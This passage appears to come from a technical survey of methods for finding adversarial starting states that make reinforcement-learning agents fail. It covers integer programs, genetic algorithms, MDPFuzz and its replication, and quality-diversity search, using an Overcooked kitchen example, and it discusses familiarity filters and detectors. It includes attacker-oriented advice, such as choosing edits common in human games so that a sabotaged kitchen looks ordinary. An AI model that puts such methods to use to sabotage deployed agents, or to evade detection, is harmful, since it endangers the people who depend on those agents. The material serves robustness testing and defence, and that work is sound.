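Panda and Vorobeychik use mathematical optimisation instead of trial and error. In their study, the defender changes the starting state to hinder an intruder who plans optimally.

They describe each state with m yes-or-no features, written as zeros and ones. This gives 2ᵐ possible states, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 features, which is far too many to test. Instead, they approximate the value function with *parity functions*. For a chosen set of features S, the parity function φ_S(x) equals +1 if an even number of those features are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. The value function is then a weighted sum:

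V(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼ(x).

Such a sum can represent any function of the features exactly if it includes all 2ᵐ parity functions, but Panda and Vorobeychik use only a small subset.

The hand-over counters illustrate how this works. Let a and b equal 1 when the attacker has covered counters A and B. The four returns, 300, 290, 290 and 60, give

V = 235 + 60φ_a + 60φ_b − 55φ_ab.

When both counters are free, all three parity functions equal +1 and the sum is 300. When both are covered, φ_a and φ_b equal −1 while φ_ab equals +1, so the sum is 60. The φ_ab term represents the interaction that single-edit scores miss.

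#### From parity functions to an integer program

An integer program minimises a weighted sum of variables, some or all of which must be whole numbers, subject to linear constraints. Solvers can rule out large groups of candidates at once by showing that none can beat the best solution found so far, so they can often prove that a solution is optimal without examining every candidate.

A parity function is not linear in the features, so Panda and Vorobeychik add two variables for each one, a whole number hⱼ and a zero-or-one variable kⱼ:

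Σ_{i in Sⱼ} xᵢ = 2hⱼ + kⱼ, and φⱼ = 1 − 2kⱼ.

If two features in the set are 1, then h = 1, k = 0 and φ = +1. If three are 1, then h = 1, k = 1 and φ = −1. The solver can find the starting state that minimises the weighted sum of parity functions plus the penalty for each changed feature.

The same program could handle an edit budget such as "change at most three features" and a placement rule such as "put at most one object on this counter", because both are linear constraints. To attack a fixed agent, the attacker would replace the optimal value function with an estimate of the agent's own.

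#### Four ways to estimate and minimise the value

Panda and Vorobeychik's baseline method computes the weights from a model of the environment's rules and rewards, which becomes slow when many features affect one another. Their three other methods learn a function Q(x, a) from experience. Q(x, a) is the return from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards.

One of these methods also uses parity functions. It begins with a small set of them, such as one for each feature, and periodically uses another integer program to find the parity function that would improve the estimates most. It adds that function if the benefit is large enough, and removes functions whose weights become small. Because the intruder will choose the best action, the final program minimises a number v, plus the cost of the changes, subject to

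v ≥ Q(x, a) for every action a.

The solver lowers v until it equals the largest Q-value, which is the intruder's estimated return.

The other two methods use a neural network for Q. The simpler one is a local search that starts from a random state, changes one random feature at a time, and keeps the change only if it lowers the estimated return plus costs. It can have the same problem with the hand-over counters. Suppose covering a counter costs 20 points and the total is 300 when both counters are free. Covering one counter lowers the return by only 10, so the total rises to 310 and the search rejects the change. Covering both would lower the return by 240 and bring the total down to 100. If the random start covers only one counter, the search reaches this state only if it tries covering the second counter before it tries uncovering the first. Uncovering the first lowers the total to 300,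 so the search would keep that change and get stuck with both counters free.

The last method speeds this up by replacing the network with a linear approximation near the current state. It uses an integer program to find the best state under that approximation, then computes a new approximation at that state and repeats. In the example network, each hidden unit either passes on a positive sum or outputs zero, so the approximation is exact until a change to the state switches a unit on or off.

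Wang and Liu also use a linear approximation, but compute it only from games in the standard kitchen. Recomputing it in a kitchen where A is already covered could reveal the harm in covering B. However, Panda and Vorobeychik's procedure accepts each new state without checking that the network's estimate has fallen, so an attacker should record the best state found so far.

#### Results in three planning domains

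Panda and Vorobeychik tested the four methods on problems from a 2014 planning competition. They admit that the problems have little connection to security, but chose them because earlier security examples were too small for a meaningful test.

| Domain | What the features describe | Number of features | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | Which machines are working | 10–60 | 11–61 |
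| Academic advising | A student's progress through 10 to 30 courses | 20–60 | 10–30 |
| Wildfire | The state of a grid of 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 cells | 18–50 | 36–100 |

Each change deducted 1 point. The four methods achieved similar results for the defender, and all did much better than leaving the starting state unchanged or changing it at random. The three learning methods scaled better than the baseline as the problems grew, mainly because they did not have to solve the planning problem explicitly. Repeated linear approximation tended to scale best.

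Changing one feature at a time worked about as well as integer programming, which suggests that interactions like the one between the hand-over counters were not a serious obstacle in these domains. All the methods may still have missed the best start. The smallest system-administration problem has only 1,024 states, few enough to check individually, but the comparison includes no exhaustive search.

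Panda and Vorobeychik also consider a defender who does not know the whole starting state. They let the defender change 40% of the features, hid another 40%, and fixed the remaining 20%. The defender sampled 500 settings of the hidden features and chose the changes that worked best on average. This did considerably better than preparing for the setting most favourable to the intruder. A saboteur who did not know where the chefs would stand could use the same approach.

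### An exact answer to an approximate problem

An integer program can find the starting state that exactly minimizes an estimated value function V̂, but that state may not be the worst one for the real agent. Suppose a kitchen with A and B covered has a true return of 60 but V̂ estimates 120, while another kitchen has a true return of 200 but V̂ estimates 100. The solver correctly reports the second kitchen as the minimum of V̂, although the agent does far worse in the first.

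If V̂ is never wrong by more than δ, the error in the attacker's choice has a limit. Let ŝ be the solver's choice and s* the truly worst start. Then

V(ŝ) ≤ V̂(ŝ) + δ ≤ V̂(s*) + δ ≤ V(s*) + 2δ.

The chosen start is therefore within 2δ of the worst. If the maximum error δ is 50 points, the agent could score up to 100 points more from the chosen start than from the worst one. For a neural network, δ is usually unknown, and minimisation tends to select states whose returns the network underestimates. The attacker can reduce this problem by running the solver repeatedly to find several good solutions, excluding those already found, and playing games from all of them.

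Learning an accurate value function may also save fewer games than expected. In the hypothetical kitchen, the function needs 448 weights to represent the bare kitchen, every single edit and every pair of edits. Without further assumptions, the attacker needs at least 448 tests to determine these weights, as many as testing each of those kitchens directly. Adding a weight for every set of three edits brings the total to 4,008, one for each kitchen. An approximation saves tests only if most interactions are negligible or the attacker can learn from more than the total return of each game.

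The table compares the searches for a budget of three edits in the hypothetical kitchen, with 100 games per test.

| Method | Access needed | Games | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random starts | Ability to run the agent | 30,000 | 95% chance of including one of the worst 1% |
| Full enumeration | Ability to run the agent | 400,700 | Includes the worst start |
| Combining gradient scores, as Wang and Liu do | The agent's network | A few recorded games, plus 1,000 to test ten starts | Highest total score, with no guarantee about return |
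| Greedy search | Ability to run the agent | Up to 8,400 | At least half the possible damage, if harm never grows in combination |
| All pairs, then a third edit | Ability to run the agent | Up to 47,300 | Includes the worst pair |
| Single swaps | Ability to run the agent | Up to 7,500 per round | No single swap does more damage |
| Integer program on an estimated value function | A model of the environment, or recorded experience | Depends on the estimate | Within 2δ of the worst start |

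The guarantees for methods that play games assume that 100 games measure each return accurately.

An attacker can combine these methods. Using single-edit scores to shorten the list before testing pairs would save many games, but it would probably discard both hand-over counters, because each looks harmless alone. The attacker can avoid this by scoring the pairs directly, running the agent's network on all 417 pairs at each step of one recorded game. This takes about 334,000 network calls and no further games, and the attacker can then play games with only the most promising pairs.

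## Genetic algorithms and fuzzing

Local search improves one kitchen at a time, while a *genetic algorithm* works on a group of kitchens, called the population. It makes new candidates by combining parts of old ones and by changing them at random. It only needs a number to rank the candidates, so the attacker does not have to inspect the agent's network.

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, used a genetic algorithm to attack Atari agents with access only to the agents' action probabilities. Each candidate was a short list of pixels and new values for them. In Breakout, changing a single pixel lowered the agents' scores considerably. The edits changed what the agents saw during play but not the game itself. Still, the search problem resembles the one in the kitchen, which is to choose a few places and decide what to put in each.

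### The algorithm

In the hypothetical kitchen with 12 free counters and two pots, a candidate is a string of 14 *genes*, one for each place that can hold something. A counter's gene is "empty", "onion" or "dish", and a pot's gene is a number of onions from zero to three. The search then runs as follows:

1. Pick an initial population of, say, 40 permitted kitchens at random.
2. Play a few games from each kitchen. Its *fitness* is the agent's usual return minus its average return from that kitchen.
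3. Select parents. A common method is the tournament, which draws two kitchens at random and makes the fitter one a parent.
4. Cross two parents to make two children. For each gene, toss a coin to decide which child inherits from which parent, or cut both strings at the same point and swap the ends.
5. Mutate some of the children by changing a gene at random.
6. Repair any child that breaks a rule.
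7. Play games from the children, keep the 40 fittest kitchens among parents and children, and return to step 3.
8. Stop after a fixed number of games, or when several generations in a row bring no improvement.

Repair is important here because only 4,008 of the about 8.5 million possible strings, including the bare kitchen, respect the budget of three edits. If two parents have three objects each, all in different places, and a coin flip decides each gene, one of the two children exceeds the budget 69% of the time. The simplest repair removes objects at random until three are left. Always removing the last ones in the string would favour counters that come early in the list.

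Other rules may need their own repairs. For example, a start with three raw onions in a pot may be unreachable in some versions of the game, and in those versions the repair can reduce the number to two. Two objects can never end up on one counter, because each counter has only one gene.

### One generation in a small kitchen

The kitchen with four counters, in which the chefs can pass onions across A or B, is small enough to work through by hand. The budget is two edits, and each gene is 1 if the attacker covers that counter and 0 if not. The agent's usual return is 300. Suppose the initial population is:

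| Counters covered | Genes (A, B, C, D) | Return | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1010 | 260 | 40 |
| B and D | 0101 | 265 | 35 |
| C and D | 0011 | 245 | 55 |
| D only | 0001 | 275 | 25 |

One tournament draws "A and C" against "D only", and "A and C" wins. Another draws "B and D" against "D only", and "B and D" wins. The fittest kitchen, "C and D", happens not to become a parent.

The algorithm cuts both parents after their first gene, giving 1|010 and 0|101, and swaps the ends. The children are 1101 and 0010. The first covers A, B and D, which is one counter too many, so the repair step removes one at random. If it removes D, the child becomes 1100. The other child covers only C, and a mutation adds B, making it 0110.

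In games played from the children, covering A and B cuts the return to 60, for a fitness of 240, and covering B and C has a fitness of 40. The four survivors are "A and B", "C and D", "A and C" and "B and C".

This generation produced the worst pair, which greedy search missed, but it took some luck. With these parents, only one of the three possible cuts produces a child with both A and B, and the repair then has to remove the right object out of three, so the chance is one in nine. Selection also favors "C and D" over any kitchen with only one hand-over counter covered, so after a few generations A and B might have disappeared from the population altogether.

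### When combining kitchens helps

Wang and Liu propose using genetic algorithms (printed as "generic algorithms" in the paper) for the general problem, with their gradient score as the fitness, but they report no experiment with them. In Overcooked, their score is a sum over edits, so sorting the single edits by score already gives the highest-scoring set. A genetic algorithm would add nothing there and might miss that set.

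Crossover is useful when independent groups of edits cause harm. Suppose a kitchen has 24 free counters, and the search can cover up to four. Covering A and B stops the chefs from passing onions, and covering E and F stops them from reaching the dishes, but covering only one counter of either pair does little. One parent covers A and B, and the other covers E and F. If a coin flip decides which of two children gets which parent's version of each gene, there is a one in eight chance that one child covers all four counters. A search that only adds two objects at random to the first parent has a 1 in 231 chance of covering E and F.

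The attacker still needs parents that already contain the pairs, and nothing guarantees that the search will find them. A run of 25 generations with 40 children each tests about 1,000 kitchens, a quarter of the hypothetical kitchen's 4,007 altered versions, so an attacker there might as well test them all. With 24 counters, two pots and a budget of four, there are about 302,000 altered kitchens. Even three games from each would take 725 million steps, so a genetic algorithm or a similar method becomes much more attractive.

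### The best of many noisy scores

Returns vary from game to game, so the measured fitness of a kitchen is only an estimate. If the return of a single game has standard deviation σ, the average of n independent games has a standard error of

σ / √n.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many games.

The search then picks the lowest averages, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 altered kitchens all have a true return of 200, and the returns of single games have a standard deviation of 60. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard errors below 200.

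| Games per kitchen | Standard error | Expected lowest average among the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 125 |
| 25 | 12 | 170 |
| 100 | 6 | 185 |

With four games per kitchen, the attacker would report a kitchen that appears to cut the return to 125 but is no worse than the other 99. If one kitchen really did have a return of 150, one of the others would usually appear to have a lower return.

If a genetic algorithm never retests survivors, a harmless starting state from which the agent happened to play a few bad games can stay in the population and keep producing children. The attacker can avoid this by playing a few more games from each survivor in every generation and averaging the scores from all of that survivor's games.

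In any case, the attacker needs to retest the best kitchens, perhaps by playing 100 new games from each of the top ten and ignoring the old scores. Choosing the lowest of the ten new averages brings back some of the bias, up to about 9 points in this example, so the attacker needs to play another 100 games from the chosen kitchen before reporting its return. Wang and Liu avoid this problem in their reported averages because they choose ten kitchens by gradient score before playing any test games and then average over all ten.

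Another option is to play every kitchen with the same random seeds, so that each start always gives the same result. This makes a search repeatable, but the start it selects may lead to failure only with those seeds. An attacker who cannot choose the seeds of the real game would have to test that start with other seeds.

### MDPFuzz

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many slightly altered inputs, recording the ones that crash it, and further altering the ones that look promising. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) applied this method to trained agents, with the starting state as the input and failures such as collisions or falls in place of crashes.

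They decided against counting changed actions as failures after a test with a simulated car. They forced a driving agent to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of a ten-second drive. With one forced frame in 100, none of 1,000 drives ended in a collision. When they forced half the frames, only 11.5% did. This is some evidence against Wang and Liu's score, which treats every departure from the agent's usual action as damage. It is not conclusive, because isolated errors at random moments may be easier to recover from than errors that a bad starting state keeps causing.

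MDPFuzz first samples starting states at random for two hours to fill a pool. For each start it measures how strongly the return reacts to a small change:

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖,

where r is the return from the start, r′ is the return from a slightly altered copy, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the alteration. In a kitchen, Δ could be one unit edit.

For the next 12 hours, it repeats a short cycle. It picks a start from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, and changes it slightly at random. It checks that the new start is valid and plays from it. If the agent crashes, it records the start as a failure. Otherwise, it adds the start to the pool if either

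- the return is lower than the return from the start it came from, or
- the sequence of states that followed is unlike those in earlier tests.

Pang and colleagues judge whether a sequence is new by fitting a statistical model to the sequences seen so far, and they keep new sequences that have a low probability density under the model. Comparing a new sequence with each of 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds, whereas the model takes a quarter of a second regardless of the number of earlier tests.

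MDPFuzz's rule about lower returns discards fewer starts than greedy search does. In the kitchen with four counters, MDPFuzz would keep a start that covers only A, even though this lowers the return by just 10 points, from 300 to 290. It might later cover B as well and find the drop to 60. To detect the first drop, it would have to play enough games to distinguish 290 from 300.

Pang and colleagues tested five systems: two that drive a simulated car, one that steers aircraft away from each other, one that moves a group of agents to landmarks, and one that controls a two-legged walker. They designed the starts so that a good enough agent could always avoid a crash. For example, the car starts at rest, and the other vehicles will not hit it if it stays there. Each 12-hour search found between 81 and 162 crashes on average. About one altered start in 21 led to a crash for one of the driving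 agents, compared with about one in 6,600 in the landmark task. Two hours of random sampling had found only one crash for that driving agent.

They then retrained the aircraft system on the failures and searched again. The new search found 29 crashes, down from 139, and the average return from 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed. Searching again is a better test than replaying the old failures because it can find new weaknesses.

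According to Pang and colleagues, the novelty rule contributed a lot to these results. When they turned it off, the search found fewer crashes for every system. On the aircraft task, the two versions did about equally well for four hours. After that, the version without the rule found almost nothing new, while the full version found 37 more crashes.

### The replication

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion about novelty. They started with the original code and found serious bugs in it. In the landmark task, for example, each game could overwrite its stored start, so the pool filled with final states instead of starting states. For most of the tasks, the code also had no version without the novelty rule. The original team suggested disabling only the line that uses the novelty score, but the simpler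 version would then still spend time computing that score. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison had this flaw.

After fixing the bugs and removing the unnecessary computation, they repeated the comparison on four tasks with equal running time. The version without novelty found more failures on three of them, but MDPFuzz still did better on the driving task.

They then rewrote both versions from scratch, added purely random testing, and ran each method for 5,000 tests in seven environments. Because each method got the same number of tests rather than the same amount of time, the simpler version's speed no longer gave it an advantage.

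| Environment | What the attacker changes at the start | Discrete start? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoidance | Positions and speeds of the aircraft | No | Without novelty, 175% more failures |
| Driving | Positions and angles of 100 vehicles | No | Without novelty, 33% more failures |
| Landmark task | Positions of the agents | No | Both versions beat random testing |
| Two-legged walker | The sequence of ground types ahead | Yes, but the walking is continuous | Both versions beat random testing |
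| Cart and pole | Position and motion of the cart and pole | No | Both versions beat random testing |
| Moon landing | The initial push on the spacecraft | No | All three methods about equal |
| Taxi | Positions of the taxi and passenger, and the destination | Yes, on an 18 by 13 grid | Both versions beat random testing |

The version without novelty always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. In every environment except driving, computing the novelty score more than doubled the total running time. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the model's two other parameters and three values of the novelty threshold, and none justified the extra computation. They advise against using this novelty model, but leave open whether a different one would help.

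Their evidence is stronger than the original comparison because it covers more environments and includes random testing. The taxi task is the closest to Overcooked because its starting states and play are both discrete. In that task, altering promising starting states worked better than random sampling, and the novelty rule made no large difference.

In the moon-landing task, a search that makes small changes to promising starts did no better than random testing. This raises doubts about mutation itself, because such a search should do well when failures are close together. Mazouni and colleagues tested four million evenly spaced starts and found that about 0.5% led to failure, with many of them close together.

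They also measured success by the number of failures, which suits a tester better than an attacker. Fifty near-copies of the same bad start count as fifty failures, but an attacker would prefer one start with a lower return.

### Searches over whole episodes

Some well-known genetic searches for failures don't search over starting states. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a tool in which each candidate is a whole episode, written as a list of states and actions. STARLA uses random starting states only to create the initial population.

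To cross two episodes, STARLA picks a state in one and looks for a state in the other where the agent's estimated return for each action is similar to that in the first state. It then joins the beginning of one episode to the end of the other. A mutation changes a state in the middle of an episode and lets the agent play on from there. The search favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, and decisions where the agent's choice between actions is nearly a tie.

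A joined episode may be impossible, so at the end Zolfagharian and colleagues run the most promising ones in the simulator. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the list, they show it the recorded state in place of the real one to see whether it then chooses the expected action. Their justification is that the two states are usually very similar and that real sensors are imperfect. Some of the failures may therefore depend on a false observation, as in the attacks that leave the true state unchanged.

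With the same number of episodes, excluding the initial population, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in a cart-and-pole task, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In a task where a car must drive out of a valley, it found 466, compared with 390. These are modest gains in tasks where failures are common, since about a third of the random cart-and-pole episodes failed.

An attacker who rearranges a kitchen does not need this kind of crossover, because combining two kitchens produces another kitchen from which the attacker can start the game directly.

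*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search over sequences of actions in the video game Super Mario Bros., always from the same starting state. The algorithm ran for 50 generations with a population of 50, and rewarded sequences for reaching new parts of the game and for playing well. It relied mainly on mutation and used crossover for only a quarter of the children.

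To put the agent in unfamiliar situations, Tappler and colleagues then play the first part of a sequence and let the agent take over. They compare the agent's reward with what the rest of the sequence would have earned. When the agents took over early in the level, only one did better than the sequences. It was well trained and had just two possible moves.

Letting the agent take over partway through a sequence of actions has two advantages for studying starting states. Every state where it takes over is reachable, because ordinary actions led there. The rest of the sequence also achieves a known return from that state, so if the agent earns less, the difference is a lower bound on its regret. In Overcooked, a tester could have the chefs follow random or evolved moves and use the resulting kitchen as a start. However, the chefs would also have moved, so the tester would have to return them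 to their usual places and then count the edits.

### Keeping many different failures

An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with variations on the best candidate. *Quality-diversity* methods prevent this by sorting candidates into categories and keeping the best one in each. In the most common version, MAP-Elites, the categories are cells in a grid. The search picks a stored candidate, changes it at random, finds the cell the result belongs to, and stores it there if the cell is empty or the new candidate is fitter than the one already there.

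This could also help with the hand-over counters. Suppose the grid has one cell for each counter that can come first in the list of covered counters. "C and D" then goes in cell C, so it cannot replace "A and C", which is in cell A. The search can later change C to B in the stored "A and C" and find the worst pair, "A and B".

Samvelyan and colleagues used MADRID, a version of MAP-Elites, to search for adversarial starting states against the football system TiZero. They divided the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's starting position and gave each area one cell for each of the 51 comparison agents, which makes 8,160 cells. A mutation shifts the players and the ball by small random distances, and the fitness is the estimated regret.

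By the end of the search, a weaker agent outperformed TiZero from about 90% of the stored starts. The average estimated regret from random starts was slightly below zero, because TiZero was usually the better player. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried filling the grid with new random starts instead of altering stored ones. This worked equally well at first but less well later, so altering stored starts helped.

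The grid revealed several separate weaknesses. TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents, and sometimes failed to stop one who ran slowly past them with the ball. It also shot from narrow angles instead of moving the ball to a better spot, and tended not to pass to teammates who had a better chance of scoring. A search for the single worst start might have found only one of these weaknesses, and fixing it would have left the others in place.

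The grid is sensitive to noise because a cell's score can only rise. Samvelyan and colleagues based each estimate on four repetitions. If the comparison agent scores half the time from some start, and TiZero never scores from it when playing against itself, the true difference is 0.5. But one time in 16, the comparison agent will score in all four games, and the start will enter the grid with an estimate of 1. A start with a true difference of 0.75 would then have trouble replacing it.

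The positions in this football search are continuous, but MAP-Elites can handle discrete starts just as well if the mutation adds, removes or moves whole objects. The categories can also describe what the agent does. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts tests by the agent's behaviour, which in a kitchen might separate games where a chef stands still from games where it picks up and puts down the same onion. In three test tasks, its method found more failures than existing methods, and a greater variety of them. Seeking novelty did not help in the replication of MDPFuzz, possibly because MDPFuzz keeps an unfamiliar start even if the agent does well from it, whereas MAP-Elites makes each start compete with others in its category.

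Testers can build these searches on *Gimitest*, which can set the starting state whenever an environment resets and leaves the choice of search to the user. Its examples include an evolutionary search, random testing, and MDPFuzz without the novelty rule, all on the moon-landing task. It also has a small discrete example from Connect Four, in which the tester varies the column of the first player's opening piece. The second player always won after four of the seven openings and lost after the other three. *Gimitest* does not include a quality-diversity search, although a user could add one. It also cannot yet run tests in parallel, which is a drawback for genetic algorithms because all the children in a generation could otherwise be tested at once.

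## Filtering perturbations by how familiar they are to the agent

Wang and Liu's attack keeps only the edits that an agent rarely encounters, because they expect unfamiliar objects to do more damage. An attacker who wants the kitchen to look ordinary would keep only the common edits instead, as would a tester who cares about failures likely to occur in normal use.

### Keep-rare and keep-common

For either filter, the attacker records games in which the trained agent plays from the standard start, then works out how often each object was in each place. The keep-rare filter, which Wang and Liu use, can then work like this:

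1. Choose a threshold, such as 1% of recorded steps.
2. Discard every edit whose frequency is above the threshold.
3. Combine the remaining edits with the highest positive scores, up to the edit budget, with at most one edit per counter or pot.

The keep-common filter differs only in the second step, where it discards every edit whose frequency is at or below the threshold.

The table applies both filters to the five edits from the earlier example, using the same made-up gradient scores. The frequencies are also made up. The threshold is 1%, and the budget is three edits.

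| Edit | Score | Frequency | Keep-rare | Keep-common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion on counter 1 | 9 | 12% | Discard | Keep |
| Dish on counter 1 | 8 | 0.2% | Keep | Discard |
| Dish on counter 4 | 6 | 0% | Keep | Discard |
| Two onions in the pot | 3 | 20% | Discard | Keep |
| Onion on counter 6 | −2 | 0% | Keep | Discard |

Without a filter, the attacker puts an onion on counter 1, a dish on counter 4 and two onions in the pot, for a total score of 18. With keep-rare, the attacker puts dishes on counters 1 and 4, for a total of 14. With keep-common, the attacker puts an onion on counter 1 and two onions in the pot, for a total of 12. The two filtered attacks share no edits.

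A filter cannot raise the total score because it only removes options, so keep-rare increases the real damage only if it corrects errors in the score. It may well do so, because the gradient score measures even sensible adaptations as damage, and an agent is most likely to adapt sensibly to edits it encounters often.

### Thresholds and recordings

Wang and Liu do not report their threshold, or whether they count steps or games. The two counts can give very different frequencies. If a chef puts a dish on a certain counter for four steps in every 800-step game, the dish is there in 100% of games but only 0.5% of steps.

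In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.1% makes keep-rare also discard the dish on counter 1, leaving only the dish on counter 4 in the attack. Raising the threshold to 15% brings back the onion on counter 1 and increases the total score to 15. At this threshold, keep-common allows only the two onions in the pot.

The number of recorded games also matters. If an edit appears in a share q of games, the chance that n independent games contain no example of it is

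(1 − q)ⁿ.

Wang and Liu record 20 games per agent for their defence. If an edit appears in 5% of games, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 recordings will include it. With 60 recordings, the chance falls to about 5%. The 20 games contain 16,000 steps, but they provide much less information than 16,000 independent observations because an onion can sit on a counter for many steps in a row. If the agent always takes its most probable action and the game has no randomness, every recording is identical, so recording more games adds no information.

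Recordings of a trained agent also omit its games from early in training, when it played badly and may often have left onions on counter 6. A training log would show whether it did, but later updates may have erased what the agent learned from those games.

Many rare edits are harmless. Suppose the agent in the hypothetical kitchen regularly puts onions on two counters and in both pots. This makes eight of the 30 possible edits common, so keep-rare removes only those eight and leaves 22. Some of the remaining edits will place objects in corners where they hardly affect the network's output, like the onion on counter 6, which has a negative score. The attacker therefore still needs the scores to choose among the 22.

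An attacker who wants to go unnoticed should also record games played by people, because the kitchen has to look normal to the people who use it, and the agent's own games are a poor guide to that. The plates in Gessler and colleagues' demo were easy for a person to put down but disabled the agents. With both sets of recordings, the attacker could keep edits that are common in human games and rare in the agent's. A tester could use the same combination to find weaknesses that ordinary users are likely to expose.

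### Does unfamiliarity cause the damage?

Wang and Liu tested the filter on its own by comparing random starts that used any permitted edits with random starts that used only edits passing the keep-rare filter. They ran 40 of each per agent. The filtered starts lowered scores more, which they take as support for their view that unfamiliar states cause failures. They plot the averages but don't state them in the text, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

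The comparison shows that the filter helps an attacker, at least one who picks edits at random, but not why it helps. The filter changes which objects the attacker places, as well as how familiar they are. Every soup begins with onions in a pot, so the filter probably removes most edits to pots. In the hypothetical kitchen, about half of all three-edit starts change a pot, and the average start has 2.4 objects on counters. If the filter removes every pot edit, all three objects go on counters. Onions in a pot save the chefs work, and objects on counters can take up space they need, so the filtered starts may be harder for any agent.

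Familiar and unfamiliar objects may also stay in place for different lengths of time. Chefs regularly clear the counters they use, so a familiar onion may be gone after a few steps, while a dish on a counter they never use may stay all game and affect every decision.

A fairer test would use two agents with different habits in the same kitchen. Suppose one passes onions over counter A and the other over counter B. A tester could run both agents from a start with an onion on A and from another with an onion on B. The best achievable return from each start does not depend on which agent plays. If each agent had higher regret from the start that was unfamiliar to it, a difference in difficulty between the two starts could not explain the result.

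Wang and Liu also point out that their attack does less damage in simpler kitchens such as Coordination Ring. They take this as another sign that unfamiliar observations cause the damage, but simpler kitchens may also be easier to play in when cluttered. Gessler and colleagues' retraining experiment, which changed only the starting states, is better evidence that lack of practice matters.

### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar kitchen

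Both filters check one edit at a time, but three familiar edits can together produce a kitchen the agent has never seen. Suppose each of three counters holds an onion in 20% of recorded steps. If the counters filled up independently, all three would hold onions in 0.8% of steps, or 128 of the 16,000. But if the chefs use only one of these counters at a time, all three are never full at once.

Keep-common allows this kitchen because each onion is familiar. Keep-rare discards all three edits for the same reason, so it excludes a start that is new to the agent. Counting pairs of edits would solve the problem here, and the hypothetical kitchen has only 417 pairs. But it has 3,560 sets of three, and most of these would probably never appear in the recordings, so their counts would not help to rank them.

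A complete state also includes where the chefs stand and what they hold. Two onions may be in the pot in 20% of recorded steps, but the chefs have usually left their starting places by then, so a state with two onions in the pot and both chefs in those places may never occur. Nearly every altered start is therefore unfamiliar when complete states are compared, which means keep-rare removes almost nothing and keep-common leaves very few starts.

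A sequence of states can be unfamiliar even if each state is common. For example, chefs may often carry onions or dishes, but never swap one for the other several times in a row. An attacker can measure how familiar a sequence is only by letting the agent play, as Pang and colleagues do for their novelty score.

### Measuring familiarity in discrete states

The example with complete states illustrates a general problem with counting. To count an agent's visits in a continuous space, researchers divide the space into cells. *SUN* (2026) explains that large cells group very different states together, while small cells leave almost every state in a cell of its own. In the kitchen, counting single edits is like using large cells, and counting complete states is like using small ones.

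Density models try to avoid this by treating a state as familiar if it is close to recorded states. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe several such methods. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump around each of the n recorded states xᵢ and adds the bumps together:

p̂(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h),

where d is the number of inputs, K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. A low density means that the state is unfamiliar. With wide bumps, an unseen kitchen can look familiar because it differs from a recorded one by a single onion. With narrow bumps, every unseen kitchen has a density near zero. Two unseen kitchens that are equally far from the recordings can also get the same density even if only one of them confuses the agent.

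Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far a state is from the average recorded state μ, and takes into account how much each input usually varies and which inputs vary together:

(x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

Σ is the covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the example with three counters, suppose λ is 0.01 and one input per counter records whether it holds an onion. A normal kitchen with an onion on one of these counters then scores about 4, and the unseen kitchen with onions on all three scores about 21, so the method detects the strange combination. However, a single onion on a counter that was empty in every recording scores about 101. Dividing by λ adds 100 of this, and it adds the same amount for every counter that was always empty, however little an onion there matters.

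An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reproduce its input. Large errors suggest an unfamiliar state, but Mittag and colleagues warn that an autoencoder can reproduce some unfamiliar inputs well. For example, one that has learned to reproduce onions on two counters might reproduce an onion on any counter. They also describe detectors that train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much the predictions differ. The networks can still make the same wrong prediction.

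Other detectors use the agent's own network. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) studies robots that learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. Its method feeds the output of the policy's observation-processing layers to two further networks. One is trained to imitate the other on ordinary observations, so a large difference between their outputs suggests that an observation is new. The paper argues that novelty in the policy's internal representation predicts failure better than novelty in the raw observation. In a kitchen, such a detector could ignore a stray onion that the agent also ignores, but it would miss a change that the agent's network fails to represent, even if that change made the usual action a mistake.

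Pang and colleagues also found, in their five systems, that starts that led to crashes looked normal but produced distinctive activity inside the agents' networks. A detector that used this activity had an AUROC above 0.78. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Screening a start before the first move

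If every legitimate game begins in the same bare kitchen, a defender can catch every altered start, with no false alarms, by comparing it with the standard one. None of these detectors is needed. Detection becomes difficult only when ordinary starts vary, as they would in a real kitchen. The defender then has to decide which differences are unusual enough to justify stopping the agent, clearing the counters or switching to a safer controller.

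The tests closest to this problem are in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes states that the agent rarely met in training from changes to the rules of the environment. Its detector tries to reconstruct each new state from the previous one and treats large errors as a warning. The detector's AUROC for rarely visited states ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across four control tasks. An older detector based on uncertainty scored between 0.76 and 0.88, and did slightly better on one task. However, the rare states in these tests were also hard to predict, for example because a spacecraft was moving unusually fast, whereas other rare states, such as a cluttered kitchen, can be perfectly predictable.

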